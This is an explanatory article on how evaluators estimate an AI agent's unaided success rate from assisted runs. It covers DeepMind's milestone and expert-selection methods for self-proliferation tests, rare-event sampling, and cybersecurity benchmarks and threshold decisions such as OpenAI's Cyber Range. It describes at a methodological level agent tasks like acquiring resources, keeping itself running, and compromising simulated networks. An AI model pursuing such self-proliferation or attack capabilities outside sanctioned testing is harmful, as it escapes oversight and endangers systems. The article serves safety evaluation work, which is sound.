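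Hou and colleagues compared the estimates with the levels that teachers had assigned on the European six-level scale, from A1 to C2. The correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.75, depending on how much practice they required from each student and on each point of grammar. The highest correlation comes from only 43 students, so its margin of error runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.86. These results show that practice with hints can produce useful estimates of ability. But the researchers did not report results without a penalty for hints, so we can't tell whether the penalty helped. The teachers also based their levels on students' whole performance in a course, rather than on an unaided test.

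An older study did use an unaided test. In *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System*, Feng and Heffernan (2010) predicted students' scores on the Massachusetts state mathematics test from 40 minutes of work in ASSISTments. One prediction used only the share of main problems students got right on the first attempt. The other also used data from when they had trouble, including their hint requests, their attempts and their success on the smaller steps into which the tutor broke a problem. Because that tutoring takes time, students covered only 11 main problems in 40 minutes in the first school year, compared with 22 without it.

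The data with tutoring covered half as many problems as the data without it, but explained 24% of the variation in state test scores in the first year, compared with 17%. In the second year, the figures were 43% and 38%. The improvement was less certain for students whose data was not used for fitting. Their average error fell from 9.0 points to 8.7 (p = 0.10).

Hints accounted for only part of this. In the first year, each additional hint per question lowered the predicted score by about 2.6 points, with the other measures held constant. In the second year, the model used the number of attempts instead of the number of hints. Students' success on the smaller steps, after the tutor had divided the problem for them, was one of the two strongest predictors in both years.

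## Google DeepMind's expert selection: assistance priced in bits

Researchers who study tutoring systems can use thousands of unaided answers to estimate how much to discount help. When an agent almost never completes a task, there are too few unaided successes to do this. Google DeepMind proposed two methods for such tasks in a 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities. In the milestone method, evaluators test each stage of a task from a prepared starting point. In the other, an expert chooses among the agent's proposed actions, and a formula converts those choices into a probability that the agent would have succeeded alone. The formula sets the discount for assistance in advance, without evidence of how much the expert helped.

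The UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* is a public version of the tests. Its ten tasks test self-proliferation, the skills an agent would need to acquire resources and keep itself running, such as setting up an email account, installing a language model or using a Bitcoin wallet. An evaluator can run the agent on a whole task or from each milestone. Evaluators use expert selection for milestones at which the agent failed all ten unguided runs.

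### Multiplying the success rates of stages

The milestone method assumes that the agent must complete a task's stages in a fixed order. The prepared starting points often come from a human-written solution, and the estimate for the whole task is the product of the agent's success rates at each stage:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of completing the second milestone, given that the agent has completed the first.

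Højmark and colleagues show that this product is a more precise estimate than the success rate on complete runs, as long as every milestone is necessary. In the earlier example of five steps that each succeed 30% of the time, the standard error is about 200% of the true value with a hundred complete runs, and about 35% with a hundred runs from each milestone.

The method deducts nothing for the prepared starting points, which is reasonable for the work of the earlier stages because the product already includes the agent's own success rates on them. But a human-written solution also gives the agent tidy files and a sound choice of method, which it might not have produced itself, so the product can be too high. Højmark and colleagues avoided most of this help by starting each stage from one of the agent's successful runs at the previous stage and allowing only as many messages as that run had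 left.

A prepared start can also make the estimate too low. Suppose an agent picks an approach at the outset that works for both stages of a task in half of its runs and for neither stage in the other half. Its true success rate is 0.5. If the agent picks afresh from each prepared start, it completes each stage half the time, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.25. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports both kinds of error from multiplying confidence estimates for an agent's individual steps. On short chains of questions, overconfidence made the product too high. On longer tasks in a simulated household, the dependence between steps, which biases the product downward, became substantial.

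DeepMind ran its agents ten times from each milestone. One task, implementing a research paper, had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty runs. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, DeepMind concluded that the probability of completing the task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700. This was the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% Bayesian interval, which treated all success rates as equally likely beforehand. Forty failures on the whole task would give a limit of about 1 in 12 by the same method. The much lower limit therefore comes mostly from assuming that the agent must get past four separate obstacles.

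The limit also applies to a single attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failures and 97.5% confidence to calculate how many tries at individual stages the agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. It could make 185 tries if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the stages it has completed. An agent that can save its work is closer to the second case.

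### Ten tasks with known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten short tasks with GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order, nine of the ten true success rates fell within the method's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten were above the interval and the other three were within it. The table shows six of the tasks.

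| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | True rate, every milestone required | True rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and rerun a program | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Time a marathon runner to the Moon | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 0.317 | 0.398 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Follow puzzles through a chain of files | 0.392 | 0.477 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
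| Calculate quantities of freon | 0.556 | 0.649 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Keep doubling a number | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Two of the seven misses were by less than 0.02, which is smaller than the sampling error in a rate measured from 100 runs. The other five are too large to dismiss as sampling error. Højmark and colleagues attribute them to the many ways of reaching a right answer that skip a milestone or reach the milestones in another order. Some runs may also have done the intermediate work but submitted it wrongly. In either case, an evaluator using these estimates as an upper limit on a dangerous ability would have set the limit too low.

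Only one of the ten tasks had a success rate below 20%, so the test provides little evidence about the very rare successes DeepMind designed the method for. Alternative routes will probably matter more on larger tasks. For instance, a programmer can fix the bugs in a large codebase in almost any order, but a fixed list of milestones would count only one of those orders.

### Choosing among sixteen actions

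In expert selection, each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N possible actions from it (16 by default in the public version) and ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each complete text. An expert chooses the first one that seems likely to make progress, and the agent continues from there. Choosing the action at rank i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.

The bit count comes from information theory. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits to communicate a choice that had probability p. DeepMind assigned rank i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which falls as i rises and adds up to 1 over all ranks.

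| Rank chosen | Probability assigned | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.1 |

Each bit of help halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone. For a task with k steps, the estimate is

P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

If the expert chooses ranks 1, 1 and 3, the help amounts to 1 + 1 + 3.6 = 5.6 bits. The estimated unaided success rate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 48.

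This effectively assumes that every agent takes its top-ranked action half the time, its second a sixth of the time and its third a twelfth of the time, however hard the step is. Ranking actions by the probability of their whole text also distorts the result, because each extra word lowers that probability. A long, correct script therefore tends to rank below a short command that achieves nothing.

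### A charge for steps the agent can do alone

Even a first-ranked choice counts as one bit of assistance. Twenty of them add up to 20 bits, which implies a success rate of about 1 in a million, although an agent whose first choice is right twenty times in a row may never fail. The doubling task in the earlier table is a similar case. The agent succeeded in 96% of complete runs, but expert selection gave an estimate of 0.004. The task had eight milestones, and eight first-ranked choices would produce almost exactly that estimate (1/2⁸ ≈ 0.0039).

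Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula could convert bits into success rates. Adding a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task would require as many bits as a hard one while still being easier for the agent to complete.

One could instead count log₂(i(i + 1)/2) bits for choosing the agent's i-th ranked action, so that first-ranked choices add nothing. Ranks 1, 1 and 3 would then total 2.6 bits, implying a 1 in 6 chance of the agent succeeding alone, and the twenty easy steps would total zero. But any count based on rank alone treats two steps the same even if the agent would take its top-ranked action 95% of the time at one and 5% of the time at the other.

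Højmark and colleagues tested the method with three expert-guided runs of each task. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and barely correlated with the true rates, with a rank correlation of about 0.06 for final-answer success. The agent solved the freon task 91% of the time, but the estimate was 0.2%, about 450 times too low. It solved the program-editing task 3% of the time, and the estimate was 0.8%. Three runs per task is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain an error as large as the one on the freon task.

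On harder tasks the error could go the other way. With 16 actions, the formula assigns at most 8.1 bits to any choice, so its estimate for a single step never falls below 1 in 272. Suppose the only useful action is one that the agent takes once in a thousand tries. Sixteen samples will include it 1.6% of the time, and whenever they do, the estimate will be at least about 3.7 times too high. Højmark and colleagues left failures out of the average because a probability of zero would correspond to infinitely many bits. If an evaluator does the same, the failures don't correct the overestimate.

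### The weight that importance sampling requires

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. The researcher samples from a distribution in which the event is more common and then gives each result a weight to correct for the change. With the right weights the estimate is unbiased, which means that it is correct on average, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains. Expert selection fits this description, since the expert makes success more common. The correct weight for a run x is

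w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the agent would produce the run alone, and q(x) is its probability when the expert selects. The estimate is the average weight over all runs, with each failure counted as zero.

Suppose that at one step the agent takes a useful action A with probability 0.6, a useless action B with probability 0.3 and another useful action C with probability 0.1. Sixteen samples will almost certainly include A, which ranks first, so the expert almost always chooses it. The correct weight is therefore 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, but DeepMind's formula gives 0.5. If the agent took A 99% of the time, the correct weight would be 0.99, and the formula would still give 0.5.

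The same rule works for the action that the agent takes once in a thousand tries. With expert selection, that action appears in 1.6% of runs, so its weight is 0.001 / 0.016 ≈ 0.063. The other 98.4% of runs count as zero, so the average is 0.001, which matches the agent's rate without help.

Correct weights still don't guarantee a good estimate from a realistic number of runs. In the example with three actions, the expert chooses C only if none of the sixteen samples is A, which happens less than once in two million steps. When it does happen, the weight is over 200,000. An evaluator will never see this and will estimate that the agent makes progress 60% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. It also notes that small discrepancies multiply over a long run. If the ratio is 10%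 too high at each of 50 steps, the final weight is 117 times its correct value.

It is also hard to know q(x), which depends on how the expert would judge actions that never came up. A simpler correction would have the expert mark every useful action among the sixteen. If 11 would make progress, the estimate for that step is 11/16, or 0.69, and a step that the agent can't get wrong gets no discount. This takes more of the expert's time and assumes that all useful actions are equally good. It also assumes that any other action would make the attempt fail, though agents often recover from a wasted command.

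### Rare-event sampling since 2024

Højmark and colleagues recommended drawing on the wider field of rare-event sampling, and mentioned weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The model starts many responses at once, each with an equal share of the total probability, called its weight. At intervals, the program groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It copies responses in promising groups that have few members, and drops some from crowded groups. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the final estimate is unbiased even if the program groups the responses badly.

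Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Compared with direct sampling, the best version of the method needed about half as many samples for the same precision, while a version that grouped unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were needed more than twice as many.

Yang and colleagues instead change the model's weights to make the event more common, then apply the p/q correction. For particular tokens that appear with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation, which is closely related to the milestone method. Both multiply conditional probabilities, but subset simulation draws each stage's samples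 from the cases that passed the previous stage, so nobody has to write a solution.

These studies estimate the probability of pieces of text, not of an agent completing a multi-step task. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". If applied to agents, weighted ensemble sampling would start only from points the agent had reached by itself, so there would be no assistance to discount. But the evaluator would have to copy the agent's environment mid-task, which is feasible for files on a virtual machine but not for a live email account or a Bitcoin payment already sent.

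DeepMind's two methods therefore still have no tested replacement for agents. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extended the milestone method from one attempt to many, but their limits depend on the untested transport assumption. The bit formula has a more serious problem, because the theory that explains its error also requires a different weight.

### Unaided attempts in DeepMind's recent reports

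Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) bases its main cybersecurity results on complete attempts, not on milestone products or bits of expert help. The agent attempted each challenge 10 to 200 times, and one success counted as solving it. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each test a single skill, but none of 13 newer ones that simulate a whole attack. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds a similar gap in AI research, where models are automating some components, but humans remain involved and overall work has not sped up significantly.

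Counting complete attempts avoids the bias against unexpected routes. On two of the 11 challenges, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Experts judged that it could probably have solved them in the intended way, and counted both as solved. Scoring against a strict list of milestones might have produced two failures.

The number of attempts has a large effect on the score. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 10% chance of solving a challenge in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 200. If all 200 attempts fail, that rules out only success rates above about 1.8%, with 97.5% confidence, so lower rates can't be distinguished from zero. The 2024 methods were an attempt to estimate rates below that level.

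For AI research tasks, the Gemini 3 Pro report generally uses the best of 16 two-hour attempts. For a task that hides the scores from the agent, it uses the average instead, because an agent working alone could not tell which of its attempts was the best.

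## Cyber benchmarks that report scores at several levels of help

Cybench, CyberGym and AgentCyberRange run the same cybersecurity tasks with different amounts of information and publish a score for each setting. Readers can use the score without help to judge what an agent can do alone, so they don't need a conversion formula like Google DeepMind's. This is harder when that score is close to zero, because these benchmarks have no rule for estimating unassisted competence from a helped score.

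### Three scores for the same forty tasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions, where a team proves that it has solved a security puzzle by submitting a secret string, the flag. Many of the tasks were too hard for the agents of 2024, so the paper also splits them into subtasks. Each subtask is a question with a known answer, and the last answer is always the flag. The agent gets the questions in order and can answer each only once.

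This produces three scores:

- Unguided performance is the share of tasks in which the agent finds the flag without seeing the questions.
- Subtask-guided performance is the share in which it finds the flag after going through the earlier questions.
- Subtask performance is the average share of questions it answers correctly.

The help consists of the questions themselves. Asking which file contains a flaw reveals that the flaw is in a single file, and the sequence of questions amounts to a plan. In one run, GPT-4o missed the second of five questions but answered the other four, including the last. It scored 0.8 for subtask performance and 1 for subtask-guided performance. DeepMind's milestone method would have treated the missed question as a failed stage, although the agent evidently didn't need to get it right.

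The table shows the results with one attempt per task.

| Model | Flags found, unguided | Flags found, subtask-guided | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 (17.5%) | 6 (15.0%) | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 (12.5%) | 7 (17.5%) | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 (10.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 (10.0%) | 4 (10.0%) | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 (7.5%) | 6 (15.0%) | 20.5% |
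| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 (7.5%) | 2 (5.0%) | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 (7.5%) | 2 (5.0%) | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 (5.0%) | 3 (7.5%) | 8.2% |

A different model leads each column. The share of questions answered is an especially poor guide to the other two scores. Llama 3.1 405B answered little more than half as many questions as Claude 3 Opus but found more flags with guidance. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a task-by-task table of Cybench results that reports only the share of questions answered. Anyone who mistook that share for a success rate would think Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 44% instead of 17.5%.

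### Guidance that seemed to lower scores

Guidance raised the scores of four models, lowered those of three and left one unchanged. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so these changes are too small to conclude much about any one model. Llama 3.1 405B had the largest change, a net gain of three tasks. The evidence that guidance helped it would be strongest if it gained three tasks and lost none. Even then, if guidance had no effect and three results changed by chance, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. A model would have to gain or lose at least six tasks, or 15 points, to pass the usual 5% test of significance. Across all eight models, the number of flags rose only from 31 to 35, out of 320 attempts.

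The two modes also had different step limits. An unguided agent could take 15 steps on a task, while a guided agent could take five on each question. On a task with five questions, the guided agent had 25 steps in total but only five to get the flag. It also kept only its last three responses and their results in memory, so it could have lost useful details from earlier questions. In some guided failures, the agent may just have run out of steps on the last question. The test would be fairer if both modes had the same total and the guided agent could carry unused steps forward.

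Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop from 17.5% to 15.0% is a difference of one task, and it disappeared when Zhang and colleagues counted the best of three attempts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o this way, each with four versions of the agent software. Guidance raised the score in six of the eight combinations and left it unchanged in the other two. The average gain was about four percentage points, or between one and two tasks. These results are better evidence that guidance helps than the single-attempt scores, though they cover only two models and the same 40 tasks.

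Equal totals can also hide a change in which tasks the agent solves. With three attempts and the standard software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% both with and without guidance. Without guidance, it solved no task that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with guidance it solved one that took 52 minutes. Because the totals were equal, it must also have failed at least one task with guidance that it had solved without guidance.

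The Cybench leaderboard still has a column for each of the three scores, but developers don't always report all three. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives only unguided results, for four open-weight models that solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of the tasks. Without guided scores for the same models, these results can't show whether guidance still makes a difference. They also aren't comparable with the single-attempt scores from 2024, because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. The four models are well behind the best current ones, so their scores don't show how many tasks a frontier model can solve unguided.

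### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger set of tasks, built from 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that reproduces a flaw. A program runs the input on the software from before and after the developers' fix, and the input passes if it crashes only the unfixed version.

There are four levels, and each includes everything from the level below. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 succeeded at each level when it ran in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. The last column shows how much the odds of success grew with each addition.

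| Level | What the agent gets | Success rate | Odds compared with the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the fix | 3.5% | – |
| 1 | A text description of the flaw | 9.4% | 2.9 times |
| 2 | A crash report showing where the program failed | 13.1% | 1.5 times |
| 3 | The fix and the repaired code | 17.1% | 1.4 times |

With this many tasks, each task is worth less than 0.07 percentage points, so the differences are much more reliable than Cybench's. But how much a level of help adds depends on the scale used to measure it. The fix added slightly more percentage points than the crash report (4.0 against 3.7) but multiplied the odds of success by slightly less. The order of the help also matters. An agent that had seen the fix first might have learned little from the crash report, since a fix usually shows where the problem was.

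The description added at level 1 helps the agent and also specifies which flaw it has to reproduce. At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw, but it normally earns no credit for finding a different one, because that flaw still causes a crash after the fix. In a separate search of current versions of 431 projects under level 0 conditions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 found 25 previously unknown flaws between them. An agent with a low score at level 0 may therefore still be able to find flaws alone, and part of the increase in scores from level 0 to level 1 comes from naming the target.

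Wang and colleagues made level 1 their main setting because public reports of flaws often include a description but no working demonstration, leaving security researchers to build one themselves. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) also chose level 1 in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, because they consider it the most realistic of the four levels and say that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. A level 1 attempt is therefore unassisted if the task is to reproduce a reported flaw, but heavily assisted if the task is to discover one.

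### Whether the gap has closed

The best agents scored about 20% at level 1 when CyberGym appeared in June 2025. Anthropic's Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. An agent that scores 90% at level 1 can gain at most ten points at level 3, where it also gets the crash report and the fix.

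The help may still be useful. GPT-4.1 gained 7.7 points between levels 1 and 3, and an agent that starts at 90% could gain as much, which would cut its failure rate from 10% to 2.3%.

The scores also limit how much a success at level 3 can reveal about level 1. Suppose GPT-4.1 has reproduced a flaw at level 3. The chance that it also reproduced the same flaw at level 1 is at most

9.4 / 17.1 ≈ 55%

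If GPT-4.1 reproduced a flaw at level 3, the chance that it also reproduced that flaw at level 1 is between zero and 55%. The chance is 55% if every flaw it reproduced at level 1 was also among its level 3 successes, and zero if the two sets don't overlap. Finding the true figure requires task-by-task results. For an agent that scores 90% at level 1 and at least as much at level 3, the chance is at least 89%. An evaluator who used GPT-4.1's figures to discount a current agent's level 3 successes would greatly underestimate what that agent can do at level 1.

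High scores at level 1 give much less information about the gap between level 0 and level 1, which matters most for the discovery of new flaws. The security company depthfirst notes that the industry still mostly publishes level 1 results, and it recommends moving to tests that include discovery. In CyberGym-E2E, one such test from the same Berkeley group, agents have to find, demonstrate and repair flaws.

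### What each piece of information bought in AgentCyberRange

More recent agents still gained a lot from help on harder tasks. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on web tasks and network tasks. The web tasks involve 110 flaws in 15 web applications. In the network tasks, the agent starts at the edge of a simulated company network and tries to gain control of as many machines as it can. The eight networks contain 156 machines in all.

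The three levels give different information in the two sets:

| Level | Web tasks | Network tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages contain flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific known weaknesses |

The agents' results differed widely at level 0. The next table gives the average success rate over three runs and then the share of targets on which at least one run succeeded.

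| Model | Web, average run | Web, any of three | Network, average run | Network, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

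(The network figures for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs in which it refused to continue for safety reasons.)

With all the help of level 2, GPT-5.5's average rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of three unaided runs succeeded closed 72% of the gap between levels 0 and 2 on the web tasks and 83% on the network tasks. Comparisons between levels therefore need to use the same number of attempts at each level, so that the effect of extra attempts isn't mistaken for the effect of added information.

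The gain is less certain on the network tasks than on the web tasks. The percentages imply about 41 scored targets, so GPT-5.5 reached about six more of them per run. An agent often has to control one machine before it can reach the next, so these six successes aren't independent, and one lucky early step can add several targets to the score.

On the web tasks, most of the improvement came from level 1, which gives agents a list of the affected pages. Agents often failed because they never reached the page with the flaw, and the list removes that obstacle. GPT-5.5 found 35% of flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. Also telling agents the type of flaw brought smaller, less consistent gains.

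On the network tasks, the map in level 1 did little for several agents, which still had to work out which machines were weak and how to get from one to another. Being told the specific weaknesses in level 2 helped more clearly. So level 1 helped a great deal in one set of tasks and little in the other, although the label and the agents were the same.

The effect of each level of help also varies between agents. The largest gain from level 0 to level 1 on the web tasks was 21.8 points, more than the 16.9 points that GPT-5.5 gained from levels 1 and 2 together. Either another agent gained more from the list of pages than GPT-5.5 did from the list and the types of flaw combined, or GPT-5.5 did worse when it was also given the types of flaw.

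### How much help a level contains

Each level of help gives the agent a certain kind of document, which may be unhelpful or even incorrect. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) compared the descriptions, crash reports and fixes in all 1,507 CyberGym tasks and found inconsistencies in 338 of them (22.4%).

In 110 of these, the description and the fix concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report. An agent at level 1 may spend its time on the wrong flaw. At level 2, it also gets the crash report, which points to the intended flaw and conflicts with the description. At level 3, it gets a fix for the wrong flaw. In nine other tasks, the description is sound but the fix is unrelated, so the material added at level 3 could mislead the agent.

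Ding and Wu then examined a full level 1 run of GLM-5.3, which passed 85.3% of the tasks. It passed 90.0% of the tasks with no inconsistency, but 63.6% of the 110 tasks whose description didn't match the fix. The misleading descriptions probably explain part of that difference, but the tasks may also differ in difficulty.

Some inputs passed by triggering the wrong flaw, because the fixed version of a program sometimes includes repairs unrelated to the task. If only inputs that trigger the intended flaw count as passes, GLM-5.3's score falls to 78.8%. That figure is provisional because a language model made many of the judgements about which flaw each input triggered, and nobody has independently checked them. The labels for the task materials are somewhat better supported. Human reviewers rechecked a sample of 90 without seeing the original labels and changed two.

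Accurate information helps an agent little if the agent already has it. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran small open-weight models on ten CyberGym tasks at level 1. In almost every run they examined, including the failed ones, the model named the function that contained the flaw and explained the flaw correctly. In the failed runs, the model could not turn that explanation into a working input. A crash report showing where the flaw was would probably have added little in those runs, but an agent that can't find the flaw in a large codebase might need nothing else.

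The choice of tasks can affect scores more than the level of help. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a public implementation of the benchmark, reports that GPT-4.1 reproduced seven of ten flaws at level 1. The same model had reproduced 9.4% of the full set at that level. The agent software differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the ten tasks were easier, since the benchmark's creators describe half of them as easy.

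To measure how much a level of help changes scores, an evaluator therefore has to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the extra information, several times each, and publish the results for each task. Missing results can make this comparison unreliable. BountyBench, another cybersecurity benchmark, tests whether agents can detect flaws when given no hint, the general class of weakness, or the class and a title. The Stanford AIMS Lab's table of BountyBench results covers only 28% of the possible agent-task pairs. If different tasks are missing under each hint condition, the average scores could differ even if the hints had no effect.

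## How evaluators judge a capability threshold when the agent had help

A developer deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards has to answer yes or no, while a benchmark can publish several scores and let readers choose among them. OpenAI's policy for these decisions, the Preparedness Framework, sets High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report OpenAI published with the model, lists automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets as one way to reach High. OpenAI has given no credit toward its thresholds for attacks that a model completed with help. METR gives full credit for some repaired runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports what agents do alone and states the conditions they worked under.

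### OpenAI's three configurations

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) introduced Cyber Range, a test in which an agent has to plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The harder of the first two networks, Online Retailer, imitates a small shop. The agent has to find an unprotected server, take an administrator's password from it, log in to the web shop, use a documented flaw to run its own code there, then copy sensitive data from cloud storage. The techniques are well known, but the agent doesn't know in advance where the weaknesses are. The other network, Simple Privilege Escalation, has only two machines and a much shorter route.

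OpenAI tested each network in three configurations:

| Configuration | What the agent gets | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The goal and an access key | pass@12 |
| With hints | A rough plan as well | pass@12 |
| With solver code | Part of the code for a solution | pass@1 |

OpenAI ran 30 trials per configuration on Online Retailer and 16 on the smaller network. Neither o3 nor o4-mini completed either network when given only the goal, or when also given the plan. Both models completed both networks fairly reliably when given the code. OpenAI concluded that the models did not pose a high autonomous operations risk, because neither had solved a network without the code. A different success rate with the code would not have changed that conclusion.

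The assisted runs showed what the models lacked. On Online Retailer, the plan listed the relevant parts of the network in rough order, and both models got much further with it. They then got stuck trying to run their own code on the web server, and the solver code got them past that step. Their success with the solver code shows that they could use it and do most of the rest, but it is little evidence that they could have written the missing part themselves. Even using the code took some skill, since older models didn't always read it properly. On the smaller network, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone alone and failed only at the final exploit.

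### Twelve attempts against one

Scores for the three configurations aren't comparable, because two allow twelve attempts and the third allows one. If an agent succeeded on 10% of attempts with or without the code, it would score 72% without the code, where it gets twelve attempts, and 10% with it. Liu and colleagues avoided this in AgentCyberRange by using three runs at every level of help.

The mismatch did no harm for o3, because an agent with no successes scores zero however many attempts the measure allows, and the score with code was high even with only one attempt. It matters more when the agent occasionally succeeds alone. In OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini completed Simple Privilege Escalation alone in 2 of 30 trials. Its success rate was therefore 7% per attempt, which the standard formula converts to a pass@12 of about 65%. By then, OpenAI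 was reporting pass@1 for runs with hints. If the model had succeeded on 65% of hinted attempts, the two scores would have been equal, and the hints would have looked useless even though they had raised the success rate about tenfold.

Zero successes is also less reassuring than it seems. With 97.5% confidence, thirty attempts without a success rule out only success rates above 11.6% per attempt, and an agent with that rate would still succeed at least once in twelve attempts 77% of the time. Sixteen attempts without a success rule out only rates above 20.6%, at which the chance of succeeding within twelve attempts is 94%. The April results on the smaller network therefore did not rule out that o3 would usually succeed within twelve attempts.

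A later model shows how easily this can happen. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed all 16 trials on the smaller network at its release in July 2025, then succeeded once in the 30 trials OpenAI ran for the August report. An agent with a true success rate of 1 in 30 would fail all 16 trials 58% of the time, so the model need not have improved.

### From solver code to unaided success

By August 2025, OpenAI had expanded the test to five networks and dropped the solver code because it made the task too easy. gpt-5-thinking-mini became the first model to complete Online Retailer with only the rough plan. The larger gpt-5-thinking did worse and completed no network alone, probably because it typically worked for a shorter time. OpenAI rated both below High, partly because gpt-5-thinking-mini needed a "nontrivial amount of aid" on every network except the simplest.

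OpenAI published the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* in November 2025. The results table in the GPT-5.3-Codex card shows this model passing all five networks, with no mention of hints. The next table shows how models came to need less help on the two original networks.

| Date | Model | Help needed on Simple Privilege Escalation | Help needed on Online Retailer | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
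| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Solver code | Solver code | Below High |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | None | Rough plan | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | None | None | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | None | None | High |

On Online Retailer, models thus succeeded with the solver code about seven months before they succeeded unaided, and with the plan about three months before. The evidence that assisted success predicted unaided success is thin, though. gpt-5-thinking-mini had completed four of the five networks with hints, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed those four without help. But it also completed the fifth, Taint Shared Content, which was not among the hinted successes OpenAI listed for either GPT-5 model. Because models soon solved all five unaided, the results can't show whether a network solved with hints was more likely to be solved unaided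 than one that wasn't.

Binary Exploitation, one of the networks that OpenAI added later, followed the same pattern. The agent has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functions and attack the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. However, OpenAI reported the assisted result after a model had already solved the network alone. It gives no assisted results for EDR Evasion or CA/DNS Hijacking, which no model in the table had solved. A fair test of whether assisted success predicts unassisted success would need those results too.

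The newer table also defines success generously. A model passes a network if any of 16 trials succeeds, so an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass 56% of the time. This makes individual results unstable. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two networks, Financial Capital and HTTPS Oracle, that both GPT-5.2 models in the table failed.

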